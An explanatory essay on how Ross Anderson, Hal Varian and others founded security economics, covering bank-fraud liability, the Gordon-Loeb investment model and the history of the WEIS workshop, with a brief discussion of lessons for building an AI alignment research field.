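# How economists and computer scientists built the field of security economics, and what it suggests for AI alignment

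## Security economics and its community in outline

Security economics is the study of how incentives, markets and human choice shape the security of computer systems. It took shape around 2000, when Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, and Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley who later became Google's chief economist, began discussing why well-designed systems kept failing. Since 2002 its researchers have met every year at the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS), which now brings together economists, computer scientists and people from law, business and public policy. They study bank fraud, software bugs, online crime, insurance against hacking, and privacy.

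The field's central claim is that systems often fail because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses from failure. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology does, contrary to the common view that security is a technical matter of better ciphers, firewalls and ways of detecting intruders. One of his examples was digital signature law, which moves the risk of a forged signature from the bank that built the system to the person whose signature was forged. The organisers of the first Workshop on Economics and Information Security made the same point in their call for papers. Anderson offered no measure to support "at least as much", but his cases do support the more modest claim that one can often predict where security will be poor by asking who bears the losses from failure.

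### British and American banks

The founding example is cash-machine fraud in the early 1990s. Bank customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", debits that they had not made, and the outcome depended on whether the bank or the customer had the burden of proof. In the American case *Judd v Citibank*, Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals, and Citibank replied that its systems could not be wrong. The judge held that this left her with a burden of proof that nobody could meet. *Liability and Computer Security* (Anderson, 1994) reports that after the ruling, American banks had to refund a disputed electronic debit within 30 days unless they could show that the customer was attempting fraud. British banks routinely told people who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

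Anderson found that although American banks carried the liability, they spent less on security than British ones. British banks and building societies bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks encrypted the PINs in software. He wrote in 2001 that the American banks still suffered much less fraud.

Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics*, a memoir of the field's early years, that Varian explained the puzzle to him in May 2000 as a classic case of moral hazard, which is carelessness by a party that does not bear all the losses from its own failures. The law shielded British banks from their customers' complaints, so the banks grew lazy, and an epidemic of fraud followed. Varian published the argument in a *New York Times* column on 1 June 2000, which the Berkman Klein Center summarises in *Managing Online Security Risks*. He concluded that the law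 should place liability on the party best able to manage the risk. For cash machines that is mostly the bank, though customers should keep some of the liability or they will become careless too.

Moral hazard explains the fraud but not, by itself, the spending, since a careless bank should also spend little on security. Anderson had concluded in 1994 that British banks bought their hardware for due diligence, because bankers wanted something to point to when they fought a customer's claim. American bankers were going to lose the money anyway and could gain only from a real fall in fraud, so they generally saw no point in buying the equipment.

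One of his cases illustrates the carelessness. A police constable named Munden came home from holiday to an empty account, found six withdrawals that he did not recall making, and complained. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The court convicted him even though it emerged at the trial that the bank had no security management function, that its programmers changed the live code as often as twice a week, and that nobody had investigated another 150 to 200 disputed transactions.

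The evidence behind the comparison is thinner than its fame suggests. Anderson knew the British side first-hand from advising in a dozen court cases over disputed withdrawals, but Varian took his facts from Anderson, so they are not independent sources. Neither Varian in his column nor Anderson in 2001 gave fraud rates for the two countries. In a later survey, *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Tyler Moore wrote only that the British result "may have been" moral hazard.

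The American advantage did not last. *Payment Card Fraud Rates in the United States Relative to Other Countries* (Hayashi 2019) compared card fraud in the United States, Australia, France and Britain and found the highest overall rate in the United States. The American rate of fraud on in-person purchases was more than three times that of the other countries in 2012, 2015 and 2016, as the Atlanta Fed (2020) noted, partly because American banks and shops began moving to chip cards in earnest only in 2015. Hayashi's figures cover shop purchases some twenty years after the cash-machine disputes, so they do not overturn Varian's reading of those disputes, but they show that a country can have strong customer rights and a lot of fraud at the same time.

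Britain has since come closer to a real test of the liability argument. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of scams in which a fraudster tricks a customer into sending money, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the first year of the rule with 2023. The monthly value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, while the firms' extra costs were £44 million to £56 million. The firms with the worst fraud rates beforehand improved most, as the argument predicts, although firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway. Because the rule applied to every firm at once, the evaluators had no comparison group, and they thought some fraud might have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover.

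The Payment Systems Regulator added that it saw no sign of the reckless behaviour by customers that some critics had predicted. British bankers made the same prediction in the 1990s, when they told Anderson that automatic refunds would bring an avalanche of false claims. American banks were then losing only about $15,000 each per year to customers who lied. The new finding is a weak test of the worry, however, because only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule, and a protection that people haven't heard of can't make them careless.

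### Externalities, hidden quality and agents

An externality is a cost or benefit of one party's action that falls on others who had no say in it. The standard security example is the denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker takes over many poorly protected computers and uses them to flood a website with traffic. Anderson, crediting Varian, observed that a person might happily spend $100 on software to protect his own computer but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Like a factory that pollutes the air, the owner of an insecure computer harms others. Varian proposed making the operators of the networks that the traffic comes from pay for the damage, since they can press their users to install protection or supply it themselves.

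Externalities can also be benefits. Anderson and Moore cite a 1997 study of Lojack, an anti-theft system for cars, by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft there plummeted, because dealing in stolen cars had become too dangerous. Owners who hadn't bought it benefited too, so each owner had less incentive to buy it than the benefit to the whole city would justify.

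Asymmetric information means that one side of a deal knows more than the other. The economist George Akerlof described its effect in 1970 using the market for used cars, and Anderson added numbers to the example. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which but buyers do not, so buyers offer the average value, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000, and the good cars stay unsold even though buyers would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew was good.

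Security products fit the story well. Most customers can't tell a good firewall from a poor one until somebody attacks, so a vendor who spends more on quality cannot charge for it, and bad products drive out good ones. Independent certification is the obvious remedy, but it can create bad incentives too. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays the laboratory that examines its product. Anderson argued that vendors would therefore shop around for the easiest examiner, and wrote that the scheme had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. Benjamin Edelman later found that websites carrying a well-known seal of approval were more likely to be malicious than sites without one. Anderson explains on his *Economics and Security Resource Page* that crooks have more to gain from a seal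 than honest merchants do, so a lax certifier ends up certifying the crooks.

The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone (the agent) to act in another's interest (the principal's) when the principal cannot fully observe the agent's effort or intent. Anderson's example is a manager who buys a security product he knows is second-rate because it comes from a famous supplier. If the product fails, the company suffers the loss, while the manager can say he bought what everybody buys and keep his job. Companies had tried to fix such problems by giving employees a stake in the firm's success, but Anderson doubted that this was enough to make security managers prudent. The problem overlaps with moral hazard, because an agent nobody can watch can be careless and leave others to bear the loss.

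### The main dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2000 | Anderson and Varian discuss bank liability and fraud in Berkeley |
| May 2002 | First WEIS, at the University of California, Berkeley |
| March 2008 | First security-economics report for ENISA, the European Union's network and information security agency |
| June 2008 | First Workshop on Security and Human Behavior (SHB), an invitation-only meeting that grew out of WEIS |
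| 2015 | The University of Cambridge opens the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which collects crime data and licenses it to academics |
| June 2026 | 25th WEIS, again in Berkeley |

The entries for 2000 and 2008 follow Anderson's memoir. He also places the first WEIS in June 2002, but the table uses the dates in the organisers' own call, 16 and 17 May. Much of the field's history comes from its founders' recollections, and this slip, though trivial, is a reason to check them against documents where any survive. WEIS announced its 2026 meeting as the "25th Annual" workshop, which fits one meeting a year since 2002 without a gap. The WEIS *Program* (2026) lists that year's keynote, by the Stanford economist Susan Athey, as the Ross Anderson WEIS Lecture.

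### Why the two disciplines are hard to combine

Economists and computer scientists can agree about the banks and still struggle to do research together, because they differ on what counts as an argument. Security engineers traditionally assume the worst. Anderson recalls that there were no attacks to study in the early days of the Internet, so researchers tested their designs against a "Dolev-Yao" opponent, an imaginary attacker who can intercept and alter every message. A single working attack is enough to reject a design. An economist asks instead what attackers and defenders will do given their costs and rewards, and either works out the answer in a simplified model or estimates an average effect from data, where one exception proves very little. In *Internet Security* (2012), Moore and Anderson sorted the field's research into theoretical, empirical and behavioural, and a reader trained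 in one of these may not know how to judge the others.

A study of American hospitals shows how the fields differ. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that hospitals that adopted encryption went on to have more data breaches. This looks absurd to a cryptographer, since nothing was wrong with the cipher. Anderson thought the software made staff careless. Many economists would first ask whether the hospitals that bought encryption already expected breaches, in which case the software may have done no harm.

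Some disputes require both ways of arguing. At the 2004 workshop, Eric Rescorla argued that typical software has so many flaws that publishing them helps attackers more than it improves the product. Rahul Telang replied that vendors would not fix anything without publication. Reasoning alone could not settle the question, because the answer depended on how many bugs large programs contain and how fast they run out. Andy Ozment, a student of Anderson's, collected the bug reports and concluded in 2005 that software gets better with age, which supported the practice of publishing flaws responsibly.

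Different publishing customs are a more mundane obstacle. Economists circulate drafts, sometimes for years, and earn credit when a journal accepts the paper. Computer scientists earn it when a selective conference publishes the paper in its proceedings, which are refereed and permanent, count as final publication, and can bar the paper from journals afterwards. A meeting that publishes proceedings therefore puts off economists, while one that doesn't offers computer scientists little reward. WEIS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 ruled out refereed proceedings, allowed whatever format is usual in an author's own field, and invited revised papers to a special issue of the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. It also asked authors to write so that people from other fields could follow, which the organisers evidently still thought necessary after a quarter of a century.

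### The interest for AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Field-building is deliberate work to create a lasting research community through meetings, publication outlets, data, training and funding. Bringing economists into alignment research would be a form of field-building. Security economics is a close precedent, because there too a technical community sought out economists, and some of them stayed.

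Security and AI alignment also seem to face similar problems. An AI developer may not bear the full cost of a system that misbehaves, and customers can rarely inspect what they are buying. A system whose aims nobody can directly observe looks much like the agent in a principal-agent problem, although economists' usual remedies, such as pay and the threat of dismissal, assume an agent who cares about money and a job.

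This kind of resemblance makes a collaboration plausible but does not show that it would produce anything. Anderson and Varian also had years of disputed withdrawals, court records that showed how particular banks worked, and two countries that had put the burden of proof on opposite sides. An economist could study that material without first learning cryptography. Anyone who hopes to repeat the exercise in alignment will have to find material that an economist can use as readily.

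## Finding a question that both economists and computer scientists need answered

Anderson described the puzzle of the British and American banks in 1994, but nobody explained it to him until 2000. By his own account, it still puzzled him that May, when he first met Varian in person. They had known each other only by email, through a conference committee on which they both served. Anderson was in Oakland, next to Berkeley, for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in his field, and arranged a dinner. Afterwards Varian drove him back to the conference hotel, where they sat in the car and talked for about an hour.

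Varian had come across Anderson's 1993 paper on cash-machine fraud. He was thinking about the online payment systems then competing for customers, and he knew that the rules on who bears a loss had mattered a great deal to the growth of credit cards. Anderson told Elisabetta Mori in an oral-history interview sixteen days before he died (*Professor Ross Anderson*, 2024) that Varian had also been consulting for an anti-virus company and could not see why so few people bought its software. With hindsight, Anderson attributed this to an externality too, because viruses of that period mostly harmed someone other than the computer's owner. If so, each field helped the other, since an economic idea explained the banks and a technical fact about viruses explained the anti-virus market.

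Anderson is the main source for this account. He wrote his 2012 memoir with his old emails in front of him, but in the interview he spoke from memory and put the meeting in May 2001. The date of Varian's column shows that the memoir has the right year. *Ross John Anderson* (Stajano, 2025), a biographical memoir by a former student, repeats the scene in the car but takes it from an interview with Anderson.

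Varian also gave Anderson *Information Rules*, a book on the economics of information industries that Varian had written with the economist Carl Shapiro. Anderson was finishing his textbook *Security Engineering* that summer and found that incentives tied its scattered case histories together. By September, Anderson recalls, he had read Varian's book a couple of times and was writing to him about security failures that happened because people did not understand "the underlying network economics". He asked Varian to check the economic passages in his draft and got his publisher's permission to reuse them as the paper "Why Information Security is Hard".

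The paper was rejected at first. Anderson told Mori that a referee wrote, "This paper contains no mathematics, send it to a management conference." He could not remember which conference had turned him down, but Stajano names the IEEE symposium. The paper caught on in October 2001, when Anderson gave it as an invited talk at the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles in Banff, Canada. When he presented it at a security conference that December, about 17 people came. Invited talks usually draw bigger crowds than ordinary papers, so the low turnout is weak evidence that the security audience was less interested. But many in the Banff audience knew the puzzle firsthand, because they had worked with government and had spent twenty or thirty years failing to persuade the big technology firms to build operating systems that would pass the Orange Book, the American government's security evaluation.

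### Why platform vendors neglect security

At Banff, Anderson explained why Windows was so insecure without assuming that Microsoft's engineers were careless. He started from three features of software markets. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The first copy may cost millions to produce but further copies cost almost nothing, so competition on price alone would drive the price towards zero. And users who have learned a system and bought programs for it find it expensive to leave. Together these features tend to produce one dominant firm, so it is extremely important to enter the market early. Anderson thought it was perfectly rational in such a market to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

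Winning the race also depends on the developers who write software for the platform. Developers came to believe that the PC would outsell the Mac, so they wrote for the PC first. Customers then bought PCs because more programs ran on them, which drew in more developers. A vendor in this position has to please developers even more than users, and strict security limits what programs may do and makes them harder to write. Windows 95 and 98 therefore had little or no security. Windows NT had access controls, but they were largely irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges. Vendors likewise left the work of administering security to users, since users had less influence on which platform won.

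Vendors do build security that helps them keep customers. A company that sold authentication chips told Anderson that some laser printers checked for the maker's own toner cartridge and quietly dropped from 1200 to 300 dots per inch if they found a competitor's. Anderson saw Microsoft's Passport, a service that let people log in to many websites with one password, as another example. It gave Microsoft data on what Passport's 40 million users bought, and it required participating sites to run Microsoft's server software.

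Anderson used a calculation from reliability theory to show why a dominant vendor would find it hard to fix its security later through testing. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find 100,000 by Anderson's count, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only 10%. (His own inputs actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes his case stronger.) One solution is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely, but that would make applications harder to develop, so a platform vendor has reason not to do it.

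The argument is persuasive, but Anderson offered it without data. Secure operating systems are also hard to build, and buyers in the 1990s may not have wanted to pay for them. His examples do not show whether vendors neglected security for these reasons or because they were racing to attract developers. He acknowledged that economists disputed parts of the theory of network effects and referred readers to their debate. He did establish a plausible motive, which led to the prediction that a vendor would tighten its security after winning the market, and in ways that suited the vendor. He told Mori that he had seen this happen again and again, though this was his impression rather than a count.

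### Others who arrived separately

Others had related ideas, and Anderson never claimed otherwise. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko had argued in 1998 that Microsoft's software and the Internet were hard to use because both had succeeded by appealing to developers. Anderson says that extending this argument to security was obvious once he had read *Information Rules*. Odlyzko also saw that strong security can reduce a system's value. In a paper that Anderson summarises, Odlyzko wrote that a digital system that stops a secretary from forging the boss's signature is as likely to hinder the office as to help it. An American research council had warned of market failure in security in 1991.

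Jean Camp wrote in *The State of Economics of Information Security* (2006) that the field began in a "nearly simultaneous and completely uncoordinated manner" at four institutions. At Carnegie Mellon, scientists in the Computer Emergency Response Team proposed a risk assessment method in 2000 to guide security spending. Shortly before that, by Camp's account, she and the economist Catherine Wolfram, both at Harvard, had published an analysis of software vulnerabilities as externalities. Anderson wrote his paper at Cambridge, and at the University of Maryland's business school, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb were studying security as a response to competitors who gather intelligence on a firm. Camp places her own work before Anderson's. As a founder she has an interest in the order, but his memoir also dates her first paper on the subject to 2000.

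"Completely uncoordinated" fits Gordon and Loeb, but it is a little strong for Odlyzko, who commented on early drafts of Anderson's material. Gordon and Loeb came to security from managerial accounting, asking how much an organisation should spend and what a breach costs it. They learned of Anderson's paper only in late 2001, when a journal was already reviewing their own first paper on how much to invest. The published version lists ten earlier works, going back to 1992, with some bearing on the economics of security, but Gordon and Loeb thought these gave little general guidance on how much to spend. Several people had evidently noticed the problem before anyone brought them together. When Anderson and Varian planned their workshop, they used AltaVista to find people who had written isolated articles and invited them.

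### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered one firm deciding how much more to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. They used four quantities:

- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more.
- *L*, the potential loss, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that an attack happens.
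- *z* is the extra money that the firm spends on security.
- *S(z, v)* is the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent *z*.

Without new spending, the firm expects to lose *vL*. Spending *z* reduces this to *S(z, v)L*, so the firm chooses *z* to make its net gain as large as possible:

[*v* − *S(z, v)*]*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assumed that without spending, the breach probability stays at *v* (*S(0, v)* = *v*), that perfectly safe information stays safe, and that each extra dollar lowers the breach probability by less than the dollar before it. They also assumed that enough spending brings the probability arbitrarily close to zero, but never to zero. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

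One simple function is *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how effective the spending is. If *v* = 0.5, *L* = $1 million and *a* = 0.00001, the expected loss with no spending is $500,000, and the first dollar spent saves *avL* = $5. The best investment is (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a* = (√5 − 1) × $100,000, or about $123,600.

| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss remaining | Spending plus expected loss |
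|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50.0% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $50,000 | 33.3% | $333,300 | $383,300 |
| $123,600 | 22.4% | $223,600 | $347,200 |
| $200,000 | 16.7% | $166,700 | $366,700 |
| $500,000 | 8.3% | $83,300 | $583,300 |

The firm should spend about a quarter of its expected loss and accept that more than one attack in five will still succeed. A security engineer used to rejecting any design with a known attack would find this hard to accept. With this function, the firm should never spend more than a quarter. If the first dollar saves *x* dollars, the best share of the expected loss to spend is (√*x* − 1)/*x*, which peaks at 25% when *x* = 4.

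Gordon and Loeb then proved that the firm should never spend more than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%, for two families of functions, *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1)^*b* with *b* at least 1, and *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1). In the second family, each extra dollar cuts the breach probability by a fixed proportion, so the best share of the expected loss to spend is ln(*x*)/*x*, which peaks at 1/*e* when *x* = *e*.

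The second family also gave a less intuitive result, that a firm may do best to ignore its most vulnerable information because protecting it costs too much. With *a* = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when *v* lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. The paper's example was a firm trying to sell one of its business units, where so many people know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost more than the secret is worth.

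The 37% rule is easy to overuse. It assumes that a firm cares only about average outcomes, makes a single decision about a single threat, and faces no fixed costs. It also assumes that the loss would fall short of catastrophe, which excludes much national infrastructure. Gordon and Loeb offered the apparent difference between their two families as a reason to trust the result. But the families are more similar than they look, because the first approaches the second's steady proportional decline as *b* grows.

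They left open whether the ceiling holds for every function that meets their basic assumptions, and it does not. If each dollar cuts the expected loss by very nearly $1.10 until hardly any loss is left, a firm expecting to lose $500,000 should spend about $455,000, or 91% of that loss. Kjell Hausken also found exceptions to the ceiling in 2006. He thought that the first money spent on security often achieves little, and that returns then rise before falling later. With a breach function of that shape, the best investment stays at zero until vulnerability reaches a critical level, then jumps, and can go well above 37%.

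Nobody could settle by algebra which shape was right, and data were scarce. Gordon and Loeb admitted there was no simple way to find the probability of an attack or of its success. Lecture slides from Colorado State University's *Quantitative Cyber-Security* describe the model as derived from economic concepts without any data. The University of Maryland (2007), Gordon and Loeb's employer, stated that tests in several settings had at least partially confirmed it. Even if that is true, a firm would be unwise to base its budget on the 37% figure.

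### Three different explanations

Anderson, Camp, and Gordon and Loeb all used economics to explain how much security people buy, but they disagreed about what goes wrong. Anderson blamed misplaced liability. He usually proposed reassigning it, but he expected businesses to invent new ways of dumping risk as fast as regulators removed the old ones.

Camp and Wolfram blamed the externality, so their remedy, according to the Cybersecurity Wiki's *Pricing Security*, was regulation or a price that makes people take the harm to others into account. They proposed tradable permits for insecure machines. Their proposal is more precise than Anderson's argument because it defines the thing to be priced, but it also relies more on markets. A different market did develop, in which security firms paid people who found vulnerabilities. But Camp pointed out that a firm that has protected its own subscribers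 against a flaw gains from leaking it, because the attacks that follow show the value of a subscription.

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm bears its own losses and chooses its security budget sensibly, and a low budget may be the right one. The model leaves out conflicts between senior managers and the head of security, which Anderson regarded as central. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, notes that *L* is the loss to the firm, so the model does not count harm to anyone else.

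Changing one number in the worked example joins the two approaches. Suppose a breach also costs the firm's customers $1 million that they cannot recover. The firm will still spend $123,600. If it had to pay for everybody's losses, *L* would be $2 million and the best investment would rise to about $216,200. The $92,600 gap measures the under-protection that Anderson and Camp described in words, and a liability rule that made the firm compensate its customers would close it.

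### A test for a shared question

These cases suggest looking for a question where one discipline has a puzzle it cannot solve, the other already has a tool for it, and neither could reach the answer alone. The platform argument meets these conditions. Security engineers had watched vendors ignore them for decades without knowing why. Economists had a theory of how firms win platform markets, but little reason to notice that access controls make programs harder to write. Only someone who knew both could see that vendors were neglecting security as a commercial strategy.

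By the same test, the Gordon-Loeb model is a weaker choice, though it is more rigorous. Managers needed to know how much to spend on security, and economists had a standard tool for working that out. But Gordon and Loeb could build the model without a security engineer, and they say they picked their first family of breach functions for its relatively simple form. The breach function was the one place where technical knowledge would have mattered, and the result depended on it, because the 37% ceiling no longer held when Hausken used a function with a different shape.

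When the question is poorly chosen, one field usually does all the work, fills in the other's part with a convenient assumption, and gets a result that changes whenever the assumption does. People in the other field may admire the paper, but they have nothing to correct and no reason to change what they do. Rejection by one discipline's referees is a much less reliable sign of a poor question, since the referee who sent Anderson to a management conference was judging the paper by how much mathematics it contained.

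The test is based on a few questions that worked, and nobody kept a list of the conversations between economists and engineers that went nowhere. Still, the test is easy to apply before anyone organizes a meeting. Anderson and Varian could have passed it in the car, because each could name something he did not understand and the other could tell him something useful about it.

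## Running the first workshop and making it annual

Anderson and Varian organized the first workshop in about seven months. Anderson spent October and November 2001 on sabbatical in Berkeley, where he and Varian discussed security with other economists, including Carl Shapiro, and planned the workshop. By 15 January 2002 their call for position papers was circulating on a cryptography mailing list. The papers were to be a page or two long and were due by 31 March. The workshop took place on 16 and 17 May at Berkeley's School of Information Management and Systems, where Varian taught.

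The organisers found some participants through an AltaVista search. Others found Anderson, including Gordon and Loeb, who contacted him about his paper and were invited to join the programme committee. Camp recalls that the organisers combined personal invitations with an open call, which could reach people a search engine would miss. Two doctoral students, Alessandro Acquisti and Stuart Schechter, also gave talks and later joined the committee. Acquisti had little need of the open call, since he had worked with Varian on part of his thesis.

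### The two days

After Varian's welcome, the programme of the Workshop on Economics and Information Security had seven sessions, each with a broad topic and a chair.

| Time | Topic | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 10:30–12:00 | History of security economics | Andrew Odlyzko |
| Thursday, 13:30–15:00 | Metrics and markets | Doug Tygar |
| Thursday, 15:30–17:00 | Optimal investments in information security | Lawrence Gordon |
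| Friday, 8:30–10:00 | Economic theory applied to information security | Martin Loeb |
| Friday, 10:30–12:30 | Incentive-compatibility of technical mechanisms | Ross Anderson |
| Friday, 13:30–15:00 | Liability | Hal Varian |
| Friday, from 15:30 | Other issues | Li Gong |

The programme listed no speakers, so it doesn't show how the chairs divided the time between talks and argument. But there was time for argument, since the sessions with a fixed end add up to nine and a half hours, or about 16 minutes for each of 35 people. With 100 people, each would have had less than six minutes.

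Some talks challenged the organisers' own work. Varian had argued in 1996 that markets for personal information could leave people better off, for instance by sparing them irrelevant advertisements. According to Anderson, Acquisti said at the workshop that this might not happen because information spreads beyond its owner's control, people are short-sighted about future harm, and the market for privacy is small. Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by what it would cost to break into it. Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Bill Lucyshyn used research on trade associations to study when firms in an industry would tell one another about their vulnerabilities.

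Camp thought the main discovery at the workshop was how much research already existed that no one had organised. Anderson wrote that scattered observations "suddenly acquired critical mass" and became a discipline. Both had helped create the event and had reason to think well of it, but the first three workshops did supply enough good papers for a book, which Camp edited with Stephen Lewis in 2004.

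### What the organisers chose, and how each choice can fail

The organisers limited attendance to about 30 or 35 people to keep the event "informal and interactive", as they put it in the call. A small meeting suits people from different fields because anyone can interrupt to ask what a word means. But the founders might fill the few places with people they already know, who leave agreeing with one another. A small meeting also turns into an ordinary security workshop if a handful of economists cancel. WEIS seems to have outgrown its limit within a year. SHB, its invitation-only offshoot, has kept to about 60 people.

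Applicants to the first workshop submitted only one or two pages, which an economist or a police officer could write without having done any security research. A committee can tell from two pages whether someone has an interesting question, but not whether they can answer it. WEIS soon moved to full papers. By the fifth workshop (2006) the organisers were fitting three into a 90-minute session, and WEIS now uses double-blind review. This probably improves the papers, but an economist new to the subject has to finish a piece of security research before she can present any. She may still attend without a paper.

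The rump session preserves some of the original informality. At WEIS in 2026, any participant could ask for up to five minutes to describe new or unfinished work. At the 2023 meeting, according to Anderson's account on Light Blue Touchpaper (2023), the Cambridge security group's blog, Mingyan Liu of the University of Michigan used her slot to look for collaborators to study what data breaches cost a company's customers, rather than the company. Three years later, she and two Michigan colleagues, Lina Alkarmi and Armin Sarabi, presented a full paper on that question at WEIS. They estimated the cost in 2021 at nearly $300 per victim, as the journalist Wendy Grossman reported in net.wars' *The Sutton effect*. Sarabi had also spoken at the 2023 meeting, so Liu may not have found him through her appeal.

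The programme committee had nine members. Varian was the only one known chiefly as an economist, so if he had resigned, the committee would have had no prominent economist. Gordon and Loeb taught accounting, Odlyzko was a mathematician, and most of the others came from computer security. People could send their papers to either co-chair, so an economist could write to Varian and an engineer to Anderson. Seven committee members chaired sessions, which gave them a stake in the event. But six also gave talks. That is hard to avoid in the first year, when few other people have anything to present, but a workshop that continues this way becomes closed to outsiders.

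A school of information belongs to neither economics nor computer science, so neither group was visiting the other's department. Anderson came to California for the IEEE security symposium in Oakland and stayed on for the workshop, and other security researchers could do the same. Economists who didn't already work at Berkeley had no such reason to be in town and would have had to pay for a special trip. The 2024 workshop in Dallas opened the day after a total solar eclipse, which could attract people from both fields.

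The organisers also invited people with experience in insurance, corporate risk management and law enforcement. These people know what losses look like in practice, and some have data, but they gain little from an academic workshop and may stay away or come to sell something. The first workshop covered cyber-insurance, but none of the speakers whom Anderson, Camp, and Gordon and Loeb name was an insurer or a police officer. In 2005 the researcher Rainer Böhme asked at WEIS why insurers were still not selling the billions of dollars of cover that optimists had predicted in 2002.

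The insurance industry eventually took part. At the 2023 meeting, Carol Aplin of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan described matching ten years of claims with the questionnaires that companies fill out when they buy cover. She found that about 20 security measures made some difference. Her colleague Scott Stransky sat on the same panel, chaired a session in 2024, and moderated a panel on measuring cyber risk in 2026. By then the academics had something to offer insurers, whose prices had doubled in 2021 and 2022 because of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

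### From one meeting to a series

WEIS has no permanent home. The WEIS archive, which lists the chairs from 2002 to 2018, shows that for four years after Berkeley every host was a member of the first committee or worked with one: Gordon and Loeb at Maryland, Odlyzko and the security writer Bruce Schneier in Minneapolis, Camp with Allan Friedman at Harvard, and Anderson in Cambridge. In 2007 Acquisti took over at Carnegie Mellon with Rahul Telang, five years after speaking at Berkeley as a student. This arrangement kept the workshop going because nobody had to run it for long, and the people best placed to take it on had already been to several.

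The workshop met in Europe every third year from 2006 to 2018, in Cambridge, London, Berlin, Delft and Innsbruck. It continued online during the pandemic, in 2020 and 2021. A reader who commented on Schneier (2024), *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Anderson, remembered talking to him at one of these online workshops. The workshop met in person again in Tulsa in 2022, with travel grants for students from the US National Science Foundation (WEIS, 2022). It then moved to Geneva in 2023, Dallas in 2024 and Tokyo, its first host city in Asia, in 2025.

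Each host brings in local people who might not have travelled. At Carnegie Mellon the keynote speaker was George Loewenstein, a leading behavioural economist on the university's faculty. In Geneva, the United Nations institute that trains diplomats welcomed the participants and joined a panel on digital sovereignty. But each host also has to start from scratch. *Trusted Computing at WEIS2003* (Nomen Nescio, 2003), an anonymous mailing-list post, described the workshop's website as "woefully out of date" sixteen days before the second meeting. Rotation also depends on a fairly small group of volunteers. Friedman chaired or co-chaired three times up to 2013, Böhme did so in 2012 and 2018, and Serge Egelman of Berkeley did so in 2016 and 2026.

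The organisers put the papers online, and by the workshop's 17th year its website linked to those from every earlier meeting (WEIS 2018). An economist wondering whether the field is relevant to her can therefore read two decades of its papers without paying or asking anyone. The same page linked to liveblogs, written by someone in the audience during the talks, for eight of the nine meetings from 2009 to 2017.

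Anderson's liveblog from Geneva records a discussion that someone reading only the papers would miss. Lefteris Andreadis had studied how cyberattacks on local governments affect their borrowing costs, and found no effect for attacks that got little publicity. That afternoon Fiona Payne presented a study of hacked towns in which small attacks with only local coverage mattered too. The two researchers and the audience argued at length about why the results differed. One possible reason was that the places Andreadis studied were mostly on the coast, while Payne's were in the middle of the country, where there may be fewer newspapers and smaller IT departments.

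### Attendance and the fight over Trusted Computing

All the attendance figures come from Anderson, who wrote that attendance doubled in 2003 and that WEIS had more than 100 attendees by 2012. If the 2002 workshop at Berkeley filled its places, about 60 to 70 people attended in 2003, and growth after that was much slower, at around 5% a year. Anderson attributed the 2003 jump "perhaps" to publicity from a dispute over Trusted Computing, in which he was one of the main combatants.

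Trusted Computing was a plan by Microsoft, Intel and other firms to add a security chip to the PC's main circuit board and change Windows to use it. The chip would monitor the computer's startup and store its cryptographic keys. In a paper for the third workshop, Bergemann, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2004) explained that the purpose was to let people keep some control over data they sent to other machines. Before receiving the data, a machine could prove that it was running approved software. A film studio might then release a film only to machines whose software would not copy it.

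Anderson applied his argument about platforms to the plan. He thought it would do little to stop computers from getting infected but would strongly encourage customers to keep using Windows and Office. A company that decides which software is approved can make it hard to open a document in a rival's program. In late June 2002, a month after the first WEIS, he published a set of questions and answers on the plan that reached a very wide audience. That November Craig Mundie, whom Anderson describes as Microsoft's third most senior executive, flew to Toulouse to debate him. Anderson developed his case in *Cryptography and Competition Policy*.

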